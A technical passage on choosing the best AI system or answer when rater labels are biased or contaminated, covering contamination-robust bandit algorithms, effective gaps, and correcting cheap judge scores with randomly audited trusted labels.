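When bias remains, a guarantee needs an assumption about how large the bias is. Altschuler and colleagues assume a limit on the share of bad samples. In their contamination model, each sample of an arm comes from the arm's true distribution with probability 1 − ε and otherwise from an arbitrary distribution, which can differ between arms and change from one sample to the next. The user needs to know only an upper limit on ε.

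Contamination can come from three kinds of adversary. An oblivious adversary fixes the distributions of the bad values in advance, while a prescient one can choose the bad values after seeing all the data. A malicious one can also make contamination more likely for some true values than for others. The malicious case fits human raters best, because a persuasive wrong answer causes errors specifically when the correct label is "no".

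Altschuler and colleagues look for the arm with the highest median, because a few extreme values can move a mean by any amount. With yes/no labels, the median can't distinguish A, B and C, which all have a median of 1. But their algorithms also work for any measure of quality that can be estimated from the samples to within a known error. The mean qualifies when labels lie between 0 and 1, because changing a share ε of them moves it by at most ε. If at most one label in twenty on each answer is wrong, no observed mean is off by more than 0.05.

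They call this error the *unavoidable bias* of arm i, Uᵢ. Even infinitely many samples can't locate the arm's quality more precisely than within Uᵢ on either side. The *effective gap* is what remains of the gap in the worst case, when raters underrate the best arm and overrate its rival as much as the limits allow:

effective gap = Δᵢ − (U* + Uᵢ),

where U* is the unavoidable bias of the best arm. With a limit of 0.05 on every answer, the effective gaps are −0.08 for B, 0 for C and 0.20 for D. If an effective gap is zero or negative, an adversary can make the two arms look equally good, and no algorithm can be sure of succeeding more than half the time.

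If all effective gaps are positive, successive elimination works almost unchanged. It still drops each arm that trails the leader by more than 2α, where α is the half-width of the interval for sampling error. Altschuler and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it returns the best arm after a number of samples of order at most

Σ ln(k/(δ·Δ̃ᵢ)) / Δ̃ᵢ²,

where k is the number of arms, Δ̃ᵢ is the effective gap of arm i, and the sum runs over all arms but the best. Their lower bound for finding the best median has the same form, apart from a small logarithmic factor.

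The effective gap therefore replaces the ordinary gap. With a limit of 0.005 on each answer's bias, the effective gaps in the example would be 0.01, 0.09 and 0.29. The algorithm would be guaranteed to find A, but it could need about four times as many labels, because the sum of 1/Δ̃ᵢ² would rise from about 2,600 to 10,100.

### Returning a set instead of a winner

With a limit of 0.05, B's effective gap is negative, a case that Altschuler and colleagues exclude by assumption. Their algorithm would continue until it dropped A and returned B. A small change to the elimination rule prevents this: drop answer i only if its average trails the leader's by more than

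2α + U_leader + Uᵢ.

The argument is the same as before, with wider intervals. With probability at least 1 − δ, every answer's quality differs from its average by at most α plus its bias limit. If answer i trails the leader by more than the threshold, its highest possible quality is below the leader's lowest possible quality, so it can't be the best. When these bounds hold, the algorithm never drops the best answer, whichever direction the biases take.

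As the number of labels grows, α shrinks towards zero and the threshold approaches 0.10. With B overrated by 0.05, the result is:

| Answer | Observed mean | Behind the leader | Possible quality | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.73 | – | 0.68–0.78 | Keep |
| A | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.65–0.75 | Keep |
| C | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.55–0.65 | Drop |
| D | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.35–0.45 | Drop |

The output is the set {A, B}, which contains the best answer. C is excluded only because raters overrate B. If they had judged all four answers correctly, C would trail A by exactly 0.10 and stay in the set.

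The one-look Hoeffding calculation eliminates D after about 190 labels per answer and C after about 11,300. No number of labels will separate A from B, but after about 2,100 labels on each, their intervals show that the observed difference is below 0.10, so further labels to compare them are pointless. The total is about 25,000 labels, or $9,000, and nearly three quarters of the labels go towards eliminating C. A team that could accept a set of three answers could stop after about 6,400 labels in total.

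If the team must publish one answer, B, the observed leader, has the better worst case. B could be worse than A by at most 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.07, while A could be worse than B by up to 0.13.

A more specific limit on rater bias leaves fewer candidate answers or requires fewer labels. If raters might overrate answers by up to 0.05 but never underrate them, the threshold for ruling out an answer falls from 0.10 to 0.05, and C can be eliminated after about 1,600 labels. Matching the answers' length and format helps in the same way if it justifies a lower limit. In pairwise comparisons, if the bias in each win rate is at most 0.05, an answer can't be the Condorcet winner once raters have been shown to prefer an opponent more than 55% of the time.

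### Which other algorithms tolerate bias?

Median elimination, which drops the worse half of the arms in each round, doesn't carry over to contaminated samples. It can drop the best arm as long as a nearly equal one survives, because ordinary gaps add up. If A is 0.01 better than B, and B is 0.01 better than C, then A is 0.02 better than C. The proof keeps the total loss across rounds below the tolerance.

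Effective gaps don't add up in this way. If bias is limited to 0.05, each replacement could add another 0.10 to the loss, since raters may underrate the arm that is dropped and overrate the one that is kept. Three replacements could add 0.30. Successive elimination avoids this because it never drops the best arm when the effective gaps are positive. The losses can accumulate only if biases change between rounds, as the contamination model allows. If each arm's bias is constant, median elimination faces an ordinary bandit problem with the observed means, and bias can add at most 0.10 to the final loss.

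Mukherjee, Chen and colleagues (2021) return to the usual goal of finding the arm with the highest mean in *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination*. They estimate each arm's mean with a *trimmed mean*, which discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest samples and averages the rest. One of their two algorithms uses successive elimination. The other resembles LUCB, but in each round it samples only the leader or the challenger, whichever has the wider interval. Both require positive effective gaps and an upper limit on ε below one half. With 10% trimmed at each end and δ = 0.05, they also need at least 600 samples per arm.

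Trimming helps against a few extreme scores on a scale from 0 to 100. It doesn't help with yes/no labels, because a mistaken "yes" looks like any other "yes". Trimming 10% at each end turns approval rates of 0.70 and 0.73 into 0.75 and about 0.79, so B still leads. It also doesn't help when every rater adds a few points to a long answer, because none of those scores stands out.

Research on dueling bandits limits the total number of corrupted comparisons instead of their share. In *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption*, Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil (2021) let an adversary reverse some of the results. Their algorithm never discards an arm completely, chooses one side of each comparison at random, and estimates the gaps only from the latest of a series of ever longer periods, so early corruption loses its influence. It doesn't need to know the number of reversals, C. The bound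 on its cumulative regret contains a term of order

K²·C/Δ_min,

where K is the number of arms and Δ_min the smallest margin by which the Condorcet winner beats a rival. They also proved that regret must grow in proportion to C.

*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) extends this approach to large sets of options described by d features. Its algorithm weights each comparison according to the model's uncertainty about it. The regret over T rounds is at most of order d√T + dC, ignoring logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the preference model.

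These results are useful against a limited attack, such as 500 fake votes, whose effect fades as real votes come in. But under a permanent bias, the total corruption C grows with the number of comparisons. If bias moves six votes in every hundred from A to B, C is 600 after 10,000 comparisons and 60,000 after a million. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) states that its bound on regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds only if C does too. Even when C meets that condition, all three guarantees concern cumulative regret, so they don't certify a winner.

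### Where could a credible limit come from?

The contamination model fits best when the team knows something about the raters. For example, a platform might be able to show that bots control at most 5% of its accounts. If the algorithm assigns accounts to answers at random, bots shift each approval rate by at most about 0.05, but this bound does not cover the biases of the human raters.

For those, a team can compare versions of an answer that differ only in length or tone, as Xu and colleagues did with language-model judges. Each test covers one feature. If length adds at most 0.03 and tone at most 0.02, a combined limit of 0.05 is reasonable only if the effects add up and nothing else matters.

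Published effect sizes suggest that 0.05 may be reasonable for differences in style between correct answers, but not for answers that may be persuasively wrong. The 24-point difference that Wen and colleagues measured between equally wrong answers requires a limit of at least 0.12 per answer. The choice changes the result in the running example:

| Assumed limit per answer | Threshold | Set returned |
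|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | {B} |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | {A, B} |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | {A, B} |
| 0.12 | 0.24 | {A, B, C} |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | {A, B, C, D} |

A limit that is too small can bring back the original failure. With a limit of 0.01, the algorithm drops A and returns B. A limit of 0.02 is also too small, because B's bias is 0.05, but the algorithm keeps A. In general, the algorithm risks dropping the best answer only if the differential bias against it exceeds its true lead plus the threshold. For A and B, this requires a threshold below 0.03.

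The labels can sometimes refute an assumed limit on rater bias, though they can't confirm one. If crowdworkers approve of B 73% of the time and pharmacists 60%, with enough labels to rule out chance, the two groups' approval rates can't both be within 0.05 of the same target quality.

A team that doesn't want to commit to one limit can report how large the bias would have to be to overturn each elimination. If the limit is the same for every answer, this is half the observed lead, or 0.165 for D, 0.065 for C and 0.015 for A. Someone who thinks a bias of 0.12 is possible would accept only the elimination of D.

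## Can a small number of trusted labels restore the guarantee?

A *trusted label* is a more expensive label that measures target quality without bias, such as a specialist's verdict or a check against a known answer. A team that can afford some of these can estimate its raters' bias directly instead of guessing a limit on it. A few hundred trusted labels are often enough to stop a bad output from winning, but separating two nearly equal outputs can take thousands.

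### Correcting the cheap score

Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Best Arm Identification with LLM Judges and Limited Human Audits*, developed this approach in January and revised it in November under the title *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*. Ordinary raters and specialists can take the place of their language-model judge and human auditors. The method rests on an identity:

mean target quality = mean cheap score + mean of (trusted label − cheap score).

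Consider four systems, A, B, C and D, where each label judges one system's answer to a new prompt. Ordinary raters approve 73% of B's answers. Specialists recheck some of those answers, and their approval rate is on average 5 points lower than the ordinary raters' on the same answers. The corrected estimate is 0.73 − 0.05 = 0.68, which is B's target quality. Subtracting the average difference gives the target quality however large the bias is and whichever system it favours.

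How many trusted labels this saves depends on how often the two kinds of label disagree. With yes/no labels, the difference is 0 when they agree and +1 or −1 when they don't, so its variance is roughly the disagreement rate. If cheap labels are plentiful, nearly all the remaining noise comes from this difference. By the rule of two standard errors, each system then needs about 8 · (disagreement rate)/Δ² trusted labels:

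| Comparison | Gap | Trusted labels alone | With cheap scores, 15% disagreement | With cheap scores, 5% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.02 | 4,300 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| A and C | 0.10 | 180 | 120 | 40 |
| A and D | 0.30 | 20 | 13 | 4 |

If C's answers are persuasive enough for raters to overrate them by 0.24, C wins every contest based on ordinary labels. At a disagreement rate of 25%, about 200 trusted labels on each of A and C would reveal the mistake. Using trusted labels alone would take slightly fewer, because the ordinary labels are so unreliable at that rate that they add noise. Ao and colleagues correct for this by giving the ordinary labels a smaller weight, which the team can learn from earlier audits.

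*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate instead. In the simplest case, a judge approves a share t of good answers and a share f of bad ones, so the observed approval rate is t·q + f·(1 − q), and

q = (observed rate − f) / (t − f).

If t and f are the same for every system, this formula preserves the order of the observed rates, and B still wins. The correction can change the winner only if the team knows the error rates for each system separately, which again requires trusted labels.

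### Choosing which answers to audit

Specialists' time is best spent on answers where the cheap score is likely to be wrong. But answers chosen this way aren't typical, so their average can be misleading. The remedy is to choose at random with known probabilities. The *audit probability* π is the chance that an answer goes to a specialist, given everything the team knows about it beforehand, including its cheap score. Each answer then contributes

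cheap score + (trusted label − cheap score)/π if a specialist audits it, and the cheap score alone if not.

Averaged over the random choice, the correction is

π · (difference/π) + (1 − π) · 0 = difference.

The π cancels, so the estimate is right on average whatever audit probabilities the team uses. If an answer had a 10% chance of being audited and is audited, its difference counts ten times because it represents ten answers like it.

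The second part of Theorem 1 in Ao and colleagues' work shows what happens without the division. There are two arms, and on both of them the cheap scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The team audits every answer with a score above 0.5 and, say, 10% of the rest. On arm 1 the trusted label always equals the cheap score. On arm 2 it is 1 when the cheap score is 0.5 or lower, and one minus the cheap score otherwise. For 1,000 answers per arm, the expected results are:

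| | Answers | Audits | Mean trusted label, arm 1 | Mean trusted label, arm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap score above 0.5 | 500 | 500 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Cheap score 0.5 or lower | 500 | 50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Plain average of the audits | | 550 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| True mean | 1,000 | | 0.50 | 0.625 |

The plain average puts arm 1 far ahead although arm 2 is better, and more audits only increase confidence in the wrong order. Every trusted label in this example is correct, so the error comes entirely from how the audits were selected.

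The weighted correction recovers the right values. The 500 high-scoring answers on arm 2 have an average difference of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, for a total of −250. The 50 audited low-scoring answers have an average difference of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each counts ten times, for a total of 375. The sum is 125, or 0.125 per answer. Adding the mean cheap score of 0.5 gives 0.625. The differences on arm 1 are all zero, so its estimate stays at 0.5.

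A small number of trusted labels can restore the guarantee if every answer has some chance of being audited, the team records that chance, and the decision to audit doesn't depend on what the trusted label would be. Specialists can unintentionally break the last condition if they skip the answers they find hardest to judge and those answers are more often wrong. The recorded probabilities then no longer match each answer's actual chance of getting a trusted label.

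Within these rules, the team can choose the probabilities that make the estimate most precise. Ao and colleagues use a *Neyman allocation*, which sets π in proportion to the square root of the expected squared difference, or, for yes/no labels, the square root of the disagreement rate. If raters and specialists disagree on 4% of short answers and 36% of long ones, this allocation makes a long answer three times as likely to be audited as a short one. If there are equal numbers of both, it matches the precision of a uniform audit rate with 20% fewer audits.

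In the January version, a simulation with four arms used 809 units with Neyman allocation and 1,552 with a uniform audit rate of 10%. The simulated judge had a bias of 0.1 on every arm, which doesn't change their order, so the simulation measured the gain in precision but didn't test whether bias that differs between arms can be corrected.

### PP-LUCB

Ao and colleagues combine the corrected estimate with LUCB, the algorithm that keeps sampling the leader and its closest challenger. They call the result PP-LUCB, after *prediction-powered inference*, the general name for correcting many cheap predictions with a few true labels. In the November version it works as follows:

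1. Collect one cheap score on each arm, and audit it with the minimum probability p.
2. Compute each arm's corrected mean and its interval.
3. Choose the leader and the challenger as LUCB does, but from the corrected means and intervals.
4. Stop and return the leader if its interval lies entirely above all the others.
5. Otherwise collect a new cheap score on the leader and the challenger. After seeing each score, choose an audit probability between p and 1, record it, and audit at random.
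6. In rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, do the same for every arm, so that none drops out for good. Then return to step 2.

Each arm's interval sums two confidence sequences, one for its mean judge score and one for its mean correction. Across all arms, each type of sequence fails with probability at most δ/2. Ao and colleagues proved that if one arm is strictly best, PP-LUCB eventually stops and returns it with probability at least 1 − δ, however biased the judge is.

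However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that PP-LUCB will stop soon. Ao and colleagues simulated four arms with true means of 0.70, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.50, where the best arm had the lowest proxy score. The minimum audit probability was 0.05, and the actual probabilities were 0.1 or 0.4. None of the 1,000 runs stopped within 2,000 rounds. By then, the leading arm's true mean was on average only 0.013 below the best arm's. But the intervals had an average width of 11.11, too wide to narrow down means that must already lie between 0 and 1.

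The minimum audit probability, p, causes this. A difference lies between −1 and 1, so after division by p it can lie between −1/p and 1/p, and the intervals allow for the worst case in that range. At p = 0.05 the range is 40 units long, compared with 1 for an ordinary score. The intervals are therefore 40 times as wide, and shrinking them to the same size takes 1,600 times as many observations. By the published formula, separating the two best arms in this simulation would take roughly 20 million evaluations of each. Plain LUCB, run only on trusted labels with the same kind of interval, would need about 12,000 labels for each.

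The interval depends only on p, the minimum audit probability, so auditing more often than this minimum doesn't narrow it. Raising p does, but even at p = 1, where a specialist checks every answer, PP-LUCB's intervals are wider than those of plain LUCB. With these intervals, PP-LUCB restores the guarantee but doesn't save any trusted labels.

### Intervals that use the actual variance

Using fewer trusted labels requires intervals that narrow when the cheap scores are accurate. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) constructs such a confidence sequence for the average human label. The method trains a predictor of the human label from the scores of several language-model judges, then audits each answer with probability proportional to the remaining uncertainty about its human label. It again sets a minimum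 audit probability and corrects for the uneven sampling.

The interval comes from an imaginary bet. For each possible value of the mean, a gambler starts with one dollar and bets that this value is wrong. If the value is right, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The 95% interval consists of the values against which the gambler hasn't yet reached $20. The method learns from past audits how to combine the human labels with the judges' scores, so wrong values drop out faster when the judges predict the human labels well.

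On votes from Chatbot Arena, the method needed about 870 human labels on average to reach an interval width of 0.10, 21% fewer than the roughly 1,100 needed by the best competing method. A conventional 95% interval of that width, calculated once from randomly chosen labels, needs at most about 385 labels and no judge. Both methods need much of their labeling because they allow stopping at any time.

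Gao and colleagues estimate one mean and don't select a best arm. A team could run their method on each of K arms with an error probability of δ/K and stop when one interval lies above the rest, since the usual argument works with any valid intervals. Intervals 0.10 wide would separate A from C, but separating A from B requires a width of about 0.02 and therefore about 25 times as many labels, or about 22,000 per system.

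### How much can a cheap judge save?

Even with better intervals, there is a limit to how many trusted labels can be saved. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its scores can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller.

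An example with 100 yes/no questions shows why. The model and the judge each answer 90 correctly, and the judge marks the model's answer as correct if it matches its own. In the best case, they make their ten mistakes on different questions. The judge then marks 80 answers as correct, all of which are, and 20 as wrong, ten of which are actually correct. Its marks explain 44% of the variance in the true results, so the team needs 44% fewer trusted labels. As both become more accurate, the best-case saving approaches 50%. In the worst case, the judge makes the same ten mistakes as the model and marks every answer as correct, so the team saves no trusted labels. The same applies to human raters who can answer the questions no better than the model.

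This calculation assumes that specialists audit a random sample. In the best case above, all the uncertainty lies in the 20 answers marked as wrong, and a team that audited only those could save nearly 90%. But the team can't know that the other 80 are correct without auditing some of them, which is why there is a minimum audit probability.

Ao and colleagues' most impressive saving comes from choosing the right items. They used BANKING77, a public dataset of bank customers' questions, each labelled with one of 77 intents. Four combinations of model and prompt classified 385 questions, with accuracies of 86.0%, 86.8%, 94.8% and 91.4%. The published intent labels served as trusted labels, and each method bought them one by one until it could name a combination within ε = 0.01 of the best:

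| Which questions get a trusted label | Mean labels | Mean cost including the model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 222 | 237.5 |
| Random questions on which the four predictions differ | 28 | 43.1 |
| Adaptive choice among those questions | 24 | 39.4 |

All four combinations gave the same prediction on 338 of the 385 questions. Whatever the true intent is, they are all correct or all wrong on these questions, so a label can't help rank them. Ignoring these questions provided most of the saving, and adaptive choice reduced the labelling cost by only a further 8.6%. The intervals in this experiment come from a rule for a fixed set of questions, not from PP-LUCB, and the result concerns accuracy on those 385 questions. Ignoring questions in this way also requires predictions that can be identical, and four written answers to a medical question will almost never match word for word.

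### Why a pairwise label can't be reused

One intent label is enough to score all four predictions. Similarly, one correct result can be used to score every answer to a calculation, and one full set of tests can be used to score every candidate program. Ao and colleagues proved that sharing such references can substantially reduce the cost. In their example with two arms, a shared reference lowers the cost of the necessary evidence from 2(c_F + c_Y) to 2c_F + c_Y, where c_F is the price of evaluating one output and c_Y is the price of a reference. If an evaluation costs one cent and a reference costs 20 cents, sharing the reference lowers the total from 42 cents to 22.

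Their algorithm for shared references takes a list of candidate probability models, one of which must be correct. When the simulated probabilities differed from the candidates by only 0.025, it picked the wrong arm in 433 of 1,000 runs, although the difference did not change which arm was best. A simpler method needs no list. It collects a reference in every round and bets on the differences between the arms' trusted scores. It stopped in all 90,000 simulated runs and picked the wrong arm once, but some runs took hundreds of thousands of rounds.

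If a specialist prefers A's answer to B's, that pairwise label helps correct the raters' win rate for A against B, but not for A against C or B against C. For example, raters might choose B over A six percentage points too often because B is longer, but show no length bias between B and C because both are long. Each pair therefore needs its own correction. A Bradley–Terry model with one bias term per output would let a label on one pair help correct the others, but the corrections would then depend on the model's accuracy.

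Ao and colleagues tested pairwise labels on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between the answers of six language models from 2023. They estimated each model's average preference score against the other five, so the best model was the Borda winner. Each method drew from a pool of 2,039 human judgments until it could identify a model within 0.05 of the best. A one-step lookahead rule needed 1,133 judgments without a judge's scores and 1,087 with them, a saving of 3.06% after including the cost of the scores. Choosing audits by Neyman allocation took 1,527 judgments, because it is designed to make every estimate precise, whereas choosing a winner only requires precision in the comparisons that are still undecided.

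### Why both labels must describe the same item

Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always benefit from an earlier project's labels without a known limit on their bias. These methods don't contradict that result, because it applies when the earlier labels and the new ones come from separate samples.

Suppose a team has a million old ratings of B that average 0.73, and collects n trusted labels on other answers from B. It can estimate the bias of the old ratings as 0.73 minus the trusted average. Subtracting that estimate from 0.73 gives back the trusted average, so the old ratings don't improve the team's estimate of B's quality.

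When a rater and a specialist label the same answer, the team can see the difference between their labels. Both say "yes" to clearly good answers and "no" to clearly bad ones, so much of the variation between answers cancels, which makes the raters' bias easier to measure than the answers' quality.

For separate samples, Yang and colleagues' algorithm LUCB-H requires the user to supply a limit Vᵢ on how far arm i's old mean can be from its new one. It calculates two intervals for each arm. One uses only the N new labels. The other pools them with the T old labels, and widens the result by

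T/(N + T) · Vᵢ,

the largest shift that the old labels could cause. If both intervals contain the true mean, so does their overlap, and LUCB-H works with that. Misleading old labels therefore do no harm as long as the limits are correct.

Old labels help mainly with comparisons that were already easy. In the bound of Yang and colleagues, each old label on arm i replaces 1 − 4ηᵢ/Δᵢ new ones, or none if this is negative, where ηᵢ is Vᵢ plus the old mean minus the new mean. If the limit Vᵢ is 0.05 and the old ratings happen to be unbiased, an old label on D replaces a third of a new one, and old labels on B and C replace none.

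Pairing also matters when the arms are single answers to one prompt. One crowdworker's verdict on answer A doesn't help predict a particular specialist's verdict on it, beyond what A's two approval rates already show. Because the two verdicts are independent, their difference is noisier than the specialist's verdict alone, so the crowdworker labels don't reduce the number of specialist labels needed. One solution is for the same person to give both labels, first a quick verdict and then a considered one after seeing the facts. Another is to choose a target that one check settles, such as whether a program passes its tests. Four trusted checks then decide among four answers, and no bandit algorithm is necessary.

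### Who can audit?

All these methods define the trusted label, whether a human audit or a vote, as the truth. This makes sense when the cheap labels come from a language model and the goal is to predict what people would say, but it doesn't help when the people themselves are biased. One of these experiments uses Chatbot Arena votes as a trusted label, yet visitors to that site strongly preferred answers that agreed with users' invalid moral claims.

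Suppose the auditors have a bias aᵢ of their own on system i. The correction replaces the raters' average with the auditors' average, so the corrected mean is

qᵢ + aᵢ.

PP-LUCB returns the system with the highest value of this sum with probability at least 1 − δ. If crowdworkers overrate B by 0.05 and specialists overrate it by 0.03, the corrected mean of B is 0.71, which beats A's 0.70. The correction removes 40% of the bias, but the procedure still picks B, the wrong system, with probability at least 1 − δ. If specialists overrate B by only 0.01, its corrected mean falls to 0.69 and A wins. The specialists can have some bias, as long as their differential bias is smaller than the true gap between the systems.

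The audits themselves give no warning of a bias that specialists and crowdworkers share, because the estimated correction is then close to zero.

Xu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested their length correction on Nectar, a dataset with seven answers per prompt. With the correction, the share of top-two answers that the method found fell from 0.58 to 0.52. But the ranking used as ground truth came from GPT-4, which favors detailed answers. The correction may have removed information about real quality, or it may have removed a bias that the GPT-4 ranking shares.

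Trusted labels can also be less independent than they look. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 code directories in the test set. A model calibrated on those experts labelled the other 39, so most of the reported agreement is agreement with a model. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) object to the more common practice of evaluating judges by how well they match crowdworkers' preferences. On difficult questions, those preferences are a poor guide to whether an answer is factually and logically correct.

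When ordinary raters are the source of the bias, trusted labels have to come from somewhere else:

- **Known answers** are the safest source, because tone and length can't influence them. They exist only for some tasks, and a weak set of tests will approve a program that merely looks right.
- **Experts** can judge open-ended answers, but a persuasive argument may also mislead an expert with three minutes per answer. Sources to consult and enough time to check them probably matter as much as credentials.
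- **Later outcomes**, such as whether a customer's problem stayed solved, measure what the team cares about most directly. They arrive late, and only for the answer that the customer received. The team therefore has to assign answers at random with recorded probabilities, as it does with audits.

A team can also check the specialists by mixing answers with known errors into their work. If the specialists catch every error in 600 such answers, the rate at which they miss errors of that kind is below 0.5% with 95% confidence. If they made no other kind of mistake, their bias on any system would be at most 0.005, too small to reverse the gap of 0.02 between A and B. The planted errors would need to be as persuasive as the real ones, since a specialist who spots every obvious mistake may still approve a well-argued wrong answer.
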